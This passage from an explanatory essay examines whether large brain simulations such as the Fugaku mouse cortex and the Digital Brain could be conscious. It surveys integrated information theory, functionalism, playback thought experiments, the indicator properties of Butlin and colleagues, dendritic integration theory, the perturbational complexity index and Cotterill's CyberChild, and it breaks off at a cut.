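This view has some support from biology, because a neuron's computation isn't neatly separate from the processes that keep it alive. In 2023, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from toxic by-products of their own metabolism. If so, a chip that responds exactly like such a neuron would have to reproduce some of its metabolism, which would make the replacement in Chalmers's first step much harder.

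Everything we confidently consider conscious is alive. But all these creatures also evolved and have nervous systems made of cells, so we can't tell from this which of their shared features matters. Kanai and Ma ask those who think consciousness requires life to say what living matter contributes that no other medium could. That is a fair demand, but functionalists haven't explained why computation should produce feeling either.

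### Why integrated information theory looks at the chips

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a different reason to doubt that simulations feel anything. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the properties IIT requires for consciousness as neither computational nor distinctively biological.

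In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) start from the properties of experience. For example, an experience is unified, so we see a whole scene rather than separate left and right halves. It also has definite limits, so it includes some things and excludes others. They infer that a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts do not.

The theory measures this with a quantity written Φ (phi). To find Φ, we imagine cutting the system in two where the cut matters least, then measure how much the cut changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. If two switches, A and B, copy each other at every step, cutting the connection in either direction makes one switch unpredictable from the state of the pair, so Φ is above zero. If B copies A but B has no effect on A, a cut from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. In general, Φ is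 zero for any network in which signals only run forwards, however sophisticated its output.

Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch use this to explain why the cerebellum seems to add little to experience despite its many neurons. It consists of small modules that work largely independently, so cutting the connections between them changes little.

They apply the same reasoning to a computer that simulates a brain, using a Blue Gene supercomputer and a Blue Brain column as their example. They argue that the simulated neurons have no causal power of their own, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the machine. The hardware is what physically exists, so the analysis has to begin with transistors and logic gates.

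A neuron in the macaque model has nearly 5,900 synapses, but the logic gates that calculate its voltage typically have only two to four inputs each. The memory cells that store one neuron's voltage don't act directly on those that store another's. Instead, a processor reads one value, does some arithmetic and writes the result elsewhere, over wires that also carry all its other data. Cuts through such a machine therefore tend to destroy little integrated information. Tononi and Koch expect it to divide into a huge number of tiny systems with very low Φ, each operating at the speed of the computer's clock.

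They only suspect this, because nobody can calculate Φ for a real computer. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues analysed systems small enough to calculate. They compared a network of simple on-off units with a basic computer that simulated it perfectly, and found that the two would not have the same experience according to IIT. The result didn't depend on what the simulated network did. Larissa Albantakis and Tononi likewise write in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) that the computer would break down into parts regardless of its software. If they are right, Fugaku has much the same tiny, separate experiences whether it simulates a mouse cortex or forecasts the weather.

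Different hardware could change this conclusion. Albantakis and Tononi accept that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected each other much as neurons do. Some neuromorphic chips, which engineers model on the brain, come closer to this. The BrainScaleS chips from Heidelberg University contain analogue circuits whose voltages physically rise and fall like a neuron's, although the chips also send spikes over shared digital links.

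However, not all neuromorphic machines are exempt from Tononi and Koch's reasoning. Rhodes and colleagues ran the column model in real time on SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine built from conventional digital processors. Each processor updates many neurons in turn and sends their spikes as packets of data, so the reasoning applies to SpiNNaker much as it does to a supercomputer.

### What critics say about IIT

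According to integrated information theory (IIT), neither what a system computes nor how it behaves determines whether it is conscious. Two machines could run the same model, produce the same spikes and control the same robot, and one could be conscious while the other is not. For any fixed length of time, a network whose signals only run forwards can match the behaviour of one with feedback. Tononi and Koch conclude that a copy of a human built from such a network could pass every behavioural test and feel nothing.

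In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an objection to IIT. Scientists test theories of consciousness by asking people what they experience. If a system with high Φ and a system with none would always give the same answers, then no answer can confirm that Φ matters. Defenders of IIT reply that we should first test the theory on humans, where Φ should fall in deep sleep and rise again in dreams, and then extend it to machines. Scientists often use this approach for cases they can't observe directly. But a computer differs from a brain in both its physical structure and the program that produces its behaviour, so applying the theory to computers would be a very large extrapolation.

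Murray Shanahan uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). If digital simulations replace a person's neurons one by one, Φ eventually collapses while the person goes on talking normally about their vivid experiences. Supporters of IIT therefore have to accept that someone's consciousness could fade without any change in their behavior, which Chalmers found very implausible.

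The theory also implies that some surprising systems are conscious. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a minimal experience. Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that too. Someone who rejects the idea of a conscious grid has less reason to rely on IIT's conclusion that a simulation feels nothing, although these implications don't refute the theory.

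Another objection is that IIT makes experience depend on states that never occur. According to the theory, silent neurons contribute to experience if they could have fired, but not if someone has disabled them. Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, questions how the mere possibility of firing can matter when the neurons are equally silent in both cases. Functionalists face a similar problem, because their view also depends on how a system would respond to other inputs.

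### Playing a brain's own spikes back to it

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, make the problem vivid with a thought experiment. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike of every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then play the recording back in three steps:

1. An electrode in each neuron forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides all other influences. The neurons fire exactly as before, and her finger presses the button.
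2. The experimenters use light to block every synapse in her brain. This changes none of the spikes, because the electrodes already control them.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and move it away, still playing the recording into all the neurons. They could go on cutting until every neuron was alone.

If spikes are all that matters, she still sees green at every step, and so do neurons scattered across a room. Most people will want to say that she stops seeing green at some step, but it is hard to say which, because the blocked synapses had no effect on the spikes at step 1, and the cuts at step 3 separate neurons that had already lost contact.

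IIT implies that she loses consciousness at the first step, because her neurons no longer influence each other. On theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, she could remain conscious until surgery changes the field. Gidon and colleagues argue that several other theories, including Larkum's own theory about dendrites, don't imply that she loses consciousness at any step. Searle's view doesn't settle whether she stays conscious, because it doesn't specify which of the brain's causal powers consciousness requires.

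Functionalists have an answer at step 1. Her brain would now do the same thing even if the light were red, so it no longer has the organisation of a brain that sees and has become like the recording in Kanai and Ma's example.

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) designed a harder version and ran it on a computer. Their simulated visual system has two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light switches on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light makes only one fire. After recording the response to green, they added a device that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference.

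When they showed the network red light, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it green light, the voltages already matched, so the device injected nothing and the neurons drove each other just as they would have without it. But the network could no longer have responded differently to another colour, so on a functionalist account its computation had changed. If experience depends on that computation, switching on a device that injects nothing can alter or end that experience. They note that IIT has the same consequence, though it fits that theory better, since IIT is about what a system could do, not what it is doing at the moment.

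A functionalist can reply that the device masks the neurons' abilities without removing them, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it won't break when dropped. Each neuron still responds to its inputs in the usual way, and the device would only intervene afterwards, so the network keeps its experience as long as the device stays idle. This reply is plausible, but it requires a principled reason to treat the device as outside the system, and functionalists don't agree on one.

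### Paused, rerun and replayed simulations

The playback experiment is far beyond present technology in a human brain, but on a computer a version of it is easy.

Pausing a simulation seems harmless on a functionalist view. A simulation already advances in separate steps, and the model's states are the same whether the next step comes a microsecond or a week later. If the model felt pain, a pause would delay the rest of the pain without shortening it.

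An exact rerun is more troubling because the program calculates every spike afresh. If researchers start a deterministic program from the same state with the same random numbers, it produces the same spikes again, but it would still respond differently to a different input. The second run therefore has everything the first had, and a functionalist should count it as a second episode of whatever was felt in the first. Kanai and Ma similarly say that two copies with the same organisation are two instances of the process. Modellers often repeat runs, so any bad experience in a simulation could occur many times without anyone intending it.

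Replaying saved spikes from a disk differs from running the simulation, because the program no longer calculates how one neuron affects another. Under both functionalism and IIT, the replay creates no new experience of the kind the original run might have had. Someone who thinks the pattern of spikes is enough for experience would have to accept that the replay might produce experience too.

Real experiments sometimes mix calculation with playback. The Blue Brain team fed recorded spike times into the thalamic fibres of its simulated rat cortex. Gidon, Aru and Larkum compare this kind of control over inputs to wearing green glasses, which limit what the brain receives without changing how it responds. In the Digital Brain's picture-rating task, the Fudan team went further and injected currents that made activity in the model's visual cortex follow a man's brain scan. The recording partly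 controlled that region, although individual neurons could still fire in many different patterns.

### Does experience need continuity in time?

Kanai, Sun and Baltieri (2026), in *The Stream of Computation*, argue that continuity in time is a missing ingredient for artificial consciousness. Their argument is aimed at language models, which compute in isolated episodes when a user sends a prompt, rather than at digital computation in general. They propose systems in which the result of each cycle feeds into the next, so that internal activity continues without outside prompting.

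The brain simulations are already continuously active during a run. Each voltage depends on the one before, and the cortex simulated on Fugaku was active without any task. But the proposal also includes continual learning and sleep-like phases, which the large models lack. The Digital Brain's timing run covered only four simulated seconds, which is hardly long enough to count as a continuing life. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, leave open how such continuous activity contributes to experience, so it is too early to treat it as a requirement.

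A stricter argument does challenge the idea that a simulation on ordinary hardware could be conscious. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) examines whether all the ingredients of a conscious moment must be present at the same instant or only occur within the same short period. On the strict version, a machine that can process only a few ingredients at once never has the whole moment, even if it processes them all in quick succession.

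The machines differ greatly on this test. The Fugaku run had about 62 neurons per node, while the Digital Brain had about six million per graphics processor. Neither updated all its neurons at once. A defender could answer that the computer's memory holds all the voltages at the same time, even if the processors update them in turn. It is also unclear why experience should need such exact timing, since signals in a real brain take milliseconds to travel between neurons.

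The looser version can give different answers depending on whether we measure real time or simulated time. Suppose a conscious moment lasts a tenth of a second. The Fugaku model needs up to 3.2 seconds to calculate that much activity, so the moment's ingredients are too spread out in real time but not in simulated time. If real time is what counts, running the same model on a faster computer could make it conscious, which seems odd.

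### Where this leaves present simulations

| Position | What feeling requires | Present simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | the right organisation, in any material | undecided: it depends on what each model contains |
| Spikes alone | the right pattern of firing | undecided, and a replayed recording counts equally |
| Searle | a brain's causal powers, or equivalent ones | no feeling |
| Seth | probably a living, self-maintaining body | very probably no feeling |
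| Tononi and Koch | hardware with high Φ | no feeling in the model, and at most tiny specks of experience in the machine |
| Strict simultaneity | all parts of a moment present at once | probably no feeling on present hardware |

Searle, Seth and supporters of IIT would say the same about a perfect simulation of a mouse on an ordinary computer, so a better connectome or a realistic brainstem wouldn't change their minds. They would disagree about a silicon copy with a physical circuit for each neuron. According to IIT, the copy could be conscious. Seth would still look for metabolism, and Searle would ask whether the circuits have the brain's causal powers. A functionalist would ask whether the organisation of either the simulation or the copy is close enough to a mouse's.

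## What do theories and measures of consciousness say about these models?

If functionalists are right, whether the Fugaku cortex or the Digital Brain is conscious depends on how it is organised. Neuroscientists have several theories about what kind of organisation produces consciousness, and none is generally accepted. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) therefore draws on the leading theories that are compatible with functionalism, and lists 14 "indicator properties" based on what each would require of a machine. The more of these a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. How much each indicator counts depends on the evidence for its theory and on how likely functionalism is to be true.

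The group wrote the list with AI systems in mind, and none of the systems it examined was a strong candidate for consciousness. A 2025 update set out the method more formally. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the update also argued that the method can accommodate theories that reject functionalism.

A sufficiently accurate copy of a brain would have whatever functions matter for consciousness, even if nobody had identified them, but in a model with statistical wiring we have to check for each function separately.

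### Recurrent processing, the easiest theory to satisfy

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly about vision. When an image reaches the eye, signals first sweep from lower visual areas to higher ones. This sweep can pick out features such as edges, but Lamme thinks it is unconscious. He thinks conscious seeing starts when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the features become an organised scene. Part of the evidence comes from masking experiments. If a second image quickly replaces a briefly flashed one, people don't see the first, although it can still affect what they do next.

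The theory doesn't require attention or the front of the brain, so it suits the macaque model, which consists of 32 vision-related areas with connections running up and down the hierarchy.

Butlin and colleagues derive two indicators from recurrent processing theory. The first is recurrence, in which a network's output feeds back into its own processing. All four of the large models have this, as do the 77,000-neuron column of Potjans and Diesmann and even two model neurons that excite each other. Butlin and colleagues call recurrence "a weak condition" that many AI systems already meet, though they think a system without it is a much worse candidate for consciousness.

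Some critics read the theory as requiring physical loops, in which the same component receives the effects of its own earlier output. That reading would rule out consciousness in every simulation on conventional hardware. Lamme told Butlin and colleagues that the theory can also be read in the weaker way, which doesn't require physical loops.

The second indicator is an organised, integrated representation of what is perceived, with objects standing out from a background. None of the four models is known to have one. The macaque model receives only random background spikes, which carry no visual information. Giving it an image as input wouldn't help much, because the neurons within each patch of cortex connect at random, with probabilities that depend on their layer and type. The patch therefore has no map of the visual field and no neurons wired to prefer edges of a particular orientation.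 The Blue Brain region receives realistic spike times from the thalamus, but these signal a touch rather than an object.

In the Digital Brain's picture-rating task, the network carried some information about the pictures, but that doesn't mean it had organised the information into a scene. *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* (2018) describes this as a general problem, saying that many brain models "lack representational capacities". The cause may be limited computing power, or neuroscience may not yet have the necessary mathematics.

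There is good reason to doubt that recurrence without any of this content is enough for consciousness. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) point out in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* that the loops between cortex and thalamus persist during deep sleep and anaesthesia, when consciousness disappears. The macaque model ran in a state that resembles the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, so it is an especially difficult example for the view that loops are sufficient.

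The theory may also be limited to explaining why a person whose brain is already conscious for other reasons sees one image and not another. Butlin and colleagues consider this narrower reading reasonable, and cite Ned Block's doubt that visual areas kept alive in a dish would be conscious. If it is right, the theory has little bearing on whether a simulated visual cortex would be conscious without the rest of a brain.

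Lamme has also suggested a biological version, in which recurrent processing matters because it recruits receptors that help synapses change. Butlin and colleagues set this version aside because it would rule out artificial systems. A more liberal functionalist could require only equations that do the same job as those receptors, but the large runs would still fail this requirement because their synapses undergo no lasting change.

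If recurrence alone were sufficient for consciousness, the Potjans and Diesmann column would be conscious when run on a gaming computer, and so would a great deal of ordinary software. That is hard to accept, and requiring an organised percept seems more reasonable.

### Workspaces, monitors and models of attention

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988 and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, requires much more. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems, or modules, that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" from which every module can use it. This process involves a network that includes frontal and parietal cortex. It happens suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, and Dehaene calls it ignition.

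Butlin and colleagues break the theory into four conditions, each more demanding than the last:

1. The system has specialised modules that work in parallel.
2. The workspace has limited capacity, so information has to compete for entry.
3. Everything in the workspace is available to all the modules.
4. The system's current state influences what enters next, so that it can consult one module after another on a complex task.

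A module is defined by the job it does. Real visual cortex is good at vision because development and experience have shaped its synapses. The 86 regions of the Fugaku cortex and the 32 of the macaque model resemble modules anatomically, and they differ in their cells and connections, but nobody has shown that any of them does a particular job. The Blue Brain region doesn't resemble a set of distinct modules even anatomically, since its eight areas all deal with touch and body position.

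No builder reports a competition for limited space either. The closest thing to a broadcast in any of these models is the spread of activity from the Digital Brain's visual cortex. But the better match in well-connected regions looks like a signal fading as it travels, whereas ignition would amplify the signal and make it available everywhere. The simulation also included no memory or decision task for which the rest of the network could use the information.

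A small network can simulate ignition without a supercomputer. In 2003 Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Jean-Pierre Changeux built one in which two stimuli arrive in quick succession and the second sometimes fails to reach the higher areas, much as people sometimes miss the second of two targets. If workspace theory is correct, this network arguably has more of what matters for consciousness than a simulation of nine million neurons at rest.

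According to higher-order theories, a conscious state is one you are in some way aware of being in. Butlin and colleagues focus on a version called perceptual reality monitoring, which Hakwan Lau and others have developed. Activity in your visual system can come from the world, from imagination or from random noise. On this theory, a monitoring mechanism distinguishes these sources, and you consciously see what it marks as reliable.

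Brain simulations easily meet one of this theory's four indicators, which requires perception modules whose activity could have more than one source, such as noise. All four models run on noise of some kind, at least part of the time. But the theory's main requirement is a mechanism that tells the noise from the signal, and none of the models has one. Another indicator requires an agent that acts on what this mechanism marks as real, but the models have no beliefs to update and take no actions.

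The last higher-order indicator concerns what experiences are like. Red looks more like orange than like green, and on this view that is because red is harder to tell apart from orange. A system therefore needs a code in which similar qualities have similar patterns of activity and relatively few neurons represent each quality. Sparse firing alone isn't enough, because the activity has to represent something. Of the simulations covered so far, the Allen Institute's 2020 model of mouse visual cortex probably comes closest to meeting this indicator, because it received real visual stimuli and its neurons prefer edges of different orientations.

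Under Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, a conscious system must have a simplified model of its own attention, much as the brain has a model of the body that helps it control movement. You are conscious of an apple when that model represents you as attending to the apple. None of the four simulations has anything that directs attention, so such a model would have nothing to represent.

| Theory | Blue Brain rat region | Macaque visual areas | Fugaku cortex | Digital Brain |
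|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing: loops | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrent processing: organised percept | no | no | no | not shown; some picture information spreads |
| Global workspace | no | areas, but no known jobs | areas, but no known jobs | activity spreads, but nothing uses it |
| Higher-order: noisy perception | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Higher-order: monitoring | no | no | no | no |
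| Attention schema | no | no | no | no |

A "no" here usually means that the builders didn't build in the function and report no sign of it. Nobody has searched the macaque model for a hidden reality monitor. But brains acquire such mechanisms through evolution and learning, and one is very unlikely to appear in a model whose synapses were assigned at random using a table of probabilities.

The models do no better on the list's remaining indicators, which cover predictive coding, agency and embodiment. Even a model with all 14 indicators might not be sentient, since most of them concern perception and thought rather than whether an experience feels good or bad (its valence). *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions Campero's 2024 catalogue of indicators for experiences with valence, which would be more relevant to welfare.

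### A theory that depends on the type of neuron

A point neuron could in principle be good enough for all these theories. But in dendritic integration theory, Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and their collaborators propose that consciousness depends on a process inside large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex.

Each of these cells receives different inputs at its two ends. The basal dendrites, near the cell body, mainly receive sensory signals. A long trunk rises from the cell body to a tuft of apical dendrites near the surface of the cortex, where the cell receives feedback from higher areas and input from parts of the thalamus. If a sensory signal makes the cell fire while feedback is reaching the tuft, calcium channels there can open and produce a long-lasting calcium spike, which travels down and turns the cell's single spike into a burst. The cell thus responds most strongly when sensory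 input fits predictions from the rest of the cortex.

The theory is that these two ends are coupled in a conscious brain and uncoupled in an unconscious one. Layer 5 cells are part of loops within the cortex and loops between the cortex and thalamus, so uncoupling their two ends would disrupt communication throughout the system. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) draw from this the testable prediction that cortical processing will be unconscious if it bypasses the layer 5 cells.

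Some of the evidence comes from anaesthesia, which stops apical input from boosting a cell's output. *Apical amplification*, which develops a closely related theory, adds that absence seizures and slow-wave sleep do the same. In 2016, Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report faint touches to a whisker. When the researchers suppressed activity in the apical dendrites, the mice missed more of the touches. *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* (Suzuki and Aru, 2025) reviews this kind of work. "Psychic cells" was the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's name for pyramidal cells.

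If the theory is right, we can rule out consciousness in some simulations without looking at their wiring. The macaque model, the Digital Brain and CerebroSim all use point neurons, which have one voltage and therefore no separate ends to couple. Adding more point neurons, even another 86 billion, wouldn't supply that coupling. Aru, Larkum and Shine conclude that consciousness in mammals depends on "more than simple connections between integrate-and-fire neurons".

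The neurons in the Fugaku cortex have hundreds of compartments, but they are "perisomatic" cells with passive dendrites. The Allen Institute places the ion channels of such cells at the cell body. A signal that arrives at the tuft therefore fades on its way to the cell body, and no calcium spike can start in the tuft to amplify it.

The Fugaku cortex therefore lacks the dendritic theory's mechanism almost as completely as a network of point neurons does. The Allen Institute's *Biophysical Modeling* (2016) describes an alternative, "all-active" versions of its cells, which have voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites as well. These versions need more computing power, which matters when a simulation already uses most of a supercomputer.

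The Blue Brain cells have active dendrites, but the theory specifically requires calcium channels in the apical dendrites. In the layer 5 cells that the project released with its 2015 column, the apical dendrites have sodium and potassium channels, while the calcium channels are at the cell body and in the axon. The 2026 model uses refitted cells. Testing whether input to the tuft turns their single spikes into bursts would show whether they have the mechanism.

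Even if it does, the simulation provides little of what the mechanism needs. Its substitute for outside input goes into the cell bodies, whereas in a living cortex much of that input would arrive at the tufts. The model also has fibres coming from the thalamus but no thalamus that responds to the cortex, so one of the two loops is incomplete. Aru, Larkum and Shine report that the coupling depends on metabotropic receptors, which are slow-acting and let chemicals such as acetylcholine change how a cell behaves. Nothing in the model switches the coupling on and off in this way.

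A functionalist could object that it shouldn't matter where in a cell two signals are combined. The mechanism needs only two compartments, and a modeller could imitate it by linking two point neurons, one for each end of the cell. If that would be enough, the theory is about a particular computation, and the Digital Brain would be fairly easy to upgrade. Aru and colleagues are less sure, because they think the relevant computation may involve processes within cells that nobody yet understands well enough to specify.

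Having the mechanism can't be sufficient for consciousness either. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* used a small model of this kind to explain a brain signal that appears when people notice a sound. Its layer 5 cells have several compartments and active calcium processes, as the dendritic theory requires, but hardly anyone would say that the model consciously hears.

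### How to calculate the perturbational complexity index

Theories ask what a system does. Another approach is to measure its activity and compare the result with measurements from people who are known to be conscious. The best-validated measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. People call the method "zap and zip", because the experimenters disturb the brain with a magnetic pulse and then see how far a computer can compress the response:

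1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record what follows. The experimenters repeat this many times and average the recordings.
2. Software estimates which patches of cortex produced the signals.
3. For every patch and every moment in roughly the next 300 milliseconds, a statistical test decides whether the activity was clearly stronger than before the pulse. The result is a grid of ones and zeros.
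4. A compression algorithm counts how many different pieces it needs to describe the grid.
5. The team divides this count by the number expected from a random grid of the same size and with the same share of ones.

Written as a formula, this is

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H corrects for the share of ones. If that share is p, then H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

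The algorithm counts the pieces it divides a string into. It reads from the left and extends each piece until it forms a sequence that hasn't occurred before, then starts the next. The two short example strings both have 16 entries and six ones, so H is 0.954 for each.

| String | Pieces | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000111111 | 0, 0000000001, 11111 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 | 1.57 |

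The scores are far too high because the correction is designed for grids with many thousands of entries, but the irregular string still scores twice as high as the orderly one. A brain scores low if its response stays near the coil or spreads everywhere as one uniform wave. It scores high only if many areas respond, each in its own way.

In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people, 102 of them healthy and 48 with brain injuries but able to communicate. They compared conditions in which people were awake, or later reported an experience such as a dream, with conditions in which they reported none. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two without error. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (Ulhaq, 2024) gives a range of 0.31 to 0.70 for awake volunteers, with lower scores in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

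Casarotto's team then applied the cut-off to patients whose state was harder to judge. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. Nine of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative also scored above it, and some of these nine may have been conscious without being able to show it. The index is an advance for such patients because it doesn't require them to move or understand instructions.

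### What happens in a slice of cortex

In 2018, Mattia D'Andola, Maria Sanchez-Vives and colleagues also adapted the index to slices of ferret cortex in a dish. They gave the slices electrical pulses and recorded the responses on a small grid of electrodes. At first, the slices alternated slowly between bursts of activity and silence, as the cortex does in deep sleep, and a pulse produced a simple, stereotyped response. These slow waves weakened and the responses became more complex when the team added noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine.

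Almudena Barbero-Castillo and colleagues followed this up in 2021 by gradually blocking inhibition in such slices. Activity became more synchronised and the complexity score fell. In an accompanying computer model, both too little and too much inhibition lowered the score.

Scores from slices can't be compared with 0.31, which applies to scalp recordings of people's responses to magnetic pulses. The change in score matters more, because drugs can shift a slice of cortex with no senses or body from simple responses to complex ones, the same direction of change as when a person wakes up. Few people conclude that the drugs made the slice conscious. A more modest explanation is that PCI detects a kind of activity that consciousness in an intact brain may require, but that cortex can also produce without being part of anything conscious.

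### Sleep and waking in simulated brains

Models have been able to switch between sleep-like and wake-like activity since at least 2005, when Sean Hill and Giulio Tononi simulated parts of two visual areas and the thalamus with thousands of spiking neurons. In the "waking" mode, the neurons fired irregularly and responded selectively to visual stimuli. When they changed a few cell properties that neuromodulators control in animals, the network produced sleep-like slow waves. The Blue Brain column made a similar switch when researchers changed its calcium level.

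There seems to be no published PCI score for any of the four large models, only for much simpler ones. Jennifer Goldman, Alain Destexhe and colleagues published the clearest example in 2023, using a program called The Virtual Brain. Their model divides the human cortex into 68 regions and connects them according to scans of nerve fibres. Each region consists of a few equations for the average activity of an excitatory and an inhibitory population of neurons, so the model has no individual neurons.

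The team controlled the model's state with one parameter, the strength of adaptation. Adaptation is a neuron's tendency to become less responsive as it keeps firing, and acetylcholine weakens it when an animal is awake. With weak adaptation, the simulated regions were active irregularly and mostly out of step, while strong adaptation produced slow waves that travelled across the cortex. The team then stimulated one region and calculated PCI from the responses. PCI was higher in the wake-like state, as it is in people who are awake.

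Isabelle Bensaid and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2019 with a model that included the thalamus. They reproduced the difference in complexity between healthy volunteers and patients by changing how strongly the thalamus and cortex were connected. Martin Breyton and colleagues varied the settings of a whole-brain model more systematically and found that complex responses appeared only in a particular range, where spontaneous activity kept reorganising itself. They then looked for signs of this range in recordings from 15 people in different states of consciousness, and the results agreed with the people's PCI scores. The new measures could be useful in hospitals because they don't require a magnetic pulse.

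### Why a high score in a model proves so little

These studies are good neuroscience because they suggest why complexity falls in sleep and predict the effects of drugs. But Goldman's simulated brain consists of a few numbers for each of 68 regions. If its wake-like score were good evidence of consciousness, we would have to take seriously the idea that a laptop running a few hundred equations becomes conscious when someone lowers a parameter.

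The reason to doubt this is that Casarotto's team validated the measure only on people, all of whom can be conscious at some time. The cut-off can show whether a brain capable of consciousness is conscious at a given moment, but not whether something is capable of consciousness at all. Something that can never be conscious might also score above it.

Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, makes the problem precise. (This is a different Koch from Tononi's co-author.) The argument applies to checklists as well as to measures, and uses the standard rule for updating a probability:

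odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is among conscious systems divided by how common it is among unconscious ones. Suppose a high score were 20 times as common among conscious patients as among unconscious ones. If you had first put the odds of consciousness at 1 to 1,000, a high score would raise them to 20 to 1,000, or about 2 percent. Doctors can estimate this ratio for patients because they have cases in which they know whether the patient was conscious. Nobody has a set of simulations known to be conscious and another known not to be, which Koch calls the problem of calibration.

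Tuning a model makes a high score even weaker evidence of consciousness. In 2023, Davide Momi and colleagues fitted a whole-brain model to the responses of 20 volunteers to magnetic pulses, and the model reproduced them well. If a modeller can adjust almost any large network until it responds like an awake brain, unconscious simulations will score high about as often as conscious ones would. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000. A high score that emerged without tuning would be somewhat more informative, but the builders still choose the noise, the number of recording sites and the statistical threshold, which can all affect it.

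Koch's second problem is that even if we knew exactly how PCI relates to consciousness in every animal, we would still have to assume that the relation holds in software. Functionalists can accept this assumption, but only if the simulation has preserved the organisation that matters, and a complexity score doesn't show that it has. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about the view that some measure of integrated, varied activity tracks consciousness, saying that nobody knows how to interpret such measures in artificial systems. PCI also grew out of integrated information theory, whose supporters would give no weight to a score from a simulation on an ordinary computer.

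To combine several indicators from the list, we also need to know how far they depend on each other. For example, a global broadcast requires signals to flow back to the perceptual modules, so any system with a broadcast already has recurrence. Counting both as separate evidence would overstate the case for consciousness.

Koch doesn't conclude that the measures are useless. Researchers could apply the same test to living brains, brain slices, brain-like chips and simulations, changing one feature at a time to see where the results diverge. Low scores could be more informative than high ones, because a simulation that failed would give us a reason to stop treating its activity as comparable to a brain's, while one that passed would have met only a minimum requirement.

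The Fugaku cortex would be a good place to start, because data from living mice already exist. In 2023, Leslie Claar and colleagues at the Allen Institute stimulated the cortex of mice while recording from it and the thalamus. In awake mice, a pulse to the deep layers caused a brief burst of spikes, then about 120 milliseconds of near silence, then a rebound. The rebound and the late part of the brain-wide response disappeared under anaesthesia, and the recordings suggest that both depend on signals passing from the cortex to the thalamus and back. The Fugaku model has no thalamus, so it probably wouldn't reproduce the part of the response that best distinguishes an awake mouse from an anaesthetised one.

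## Is a small model with a body and drives a stronger candidate than a large cortex?

A complexity score measures how a network responds to a pulse, not whether anything is good or bad for the network. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains, was thinking about the second issue when he compared the big simulations of the time, including a generic piece of cortex with 22 million neurons, IBM's billion-neuron network and Izhikevich's run with 100 billion. The one he said he worried about was CyberChild, a virtual baby with about 21 neurons in each brain region.

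Sandberg's reason was that CyberChild's few neurons linked many brain regions into a fairly complex network. He thought this made it more meaningful as an organism than a model such as Spaun, which solves problems but has almost no body. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he said he was "not worried about any simulation right now", though he expected this to change within a few years. But his comparison suggests that a model's organisation could matter more than its size.

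### A simulated baby that needs milk

Rodney Cotterill, a biophysicist at the Technical University of Denmark, built CyberChild to search for the neural basis of consciousness. Each of its units represents a group of neurons and is either on or off (Cotterill, 2003, *CyberChild*). The units are cruder than point neurons because they have no voltage and no spikes. *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008) reports 20 units per region, about half of them active at any time. The regions include the thalamus, hippocampus, amygdala and parts of the cortex that control movement, and their connections follow known anatomy. Even with fifty regions, the network would have only a thousand units.

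The body is more elaborate, with muscles for the limbs and voice, a stomach, a bladder, and receptors for touch, sound and pain. Blood sugar falls as the baby uses energy and rises as it digests milk. The milk then becomes urine, which fills the bladder and raises a discomfort level. If blood sugar reaches zero, the baby counts as dead.

Two conditions have to hold at once before hunger triggers the pain receptors:

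hunger pain = on if M < m and S < s, otherwise off

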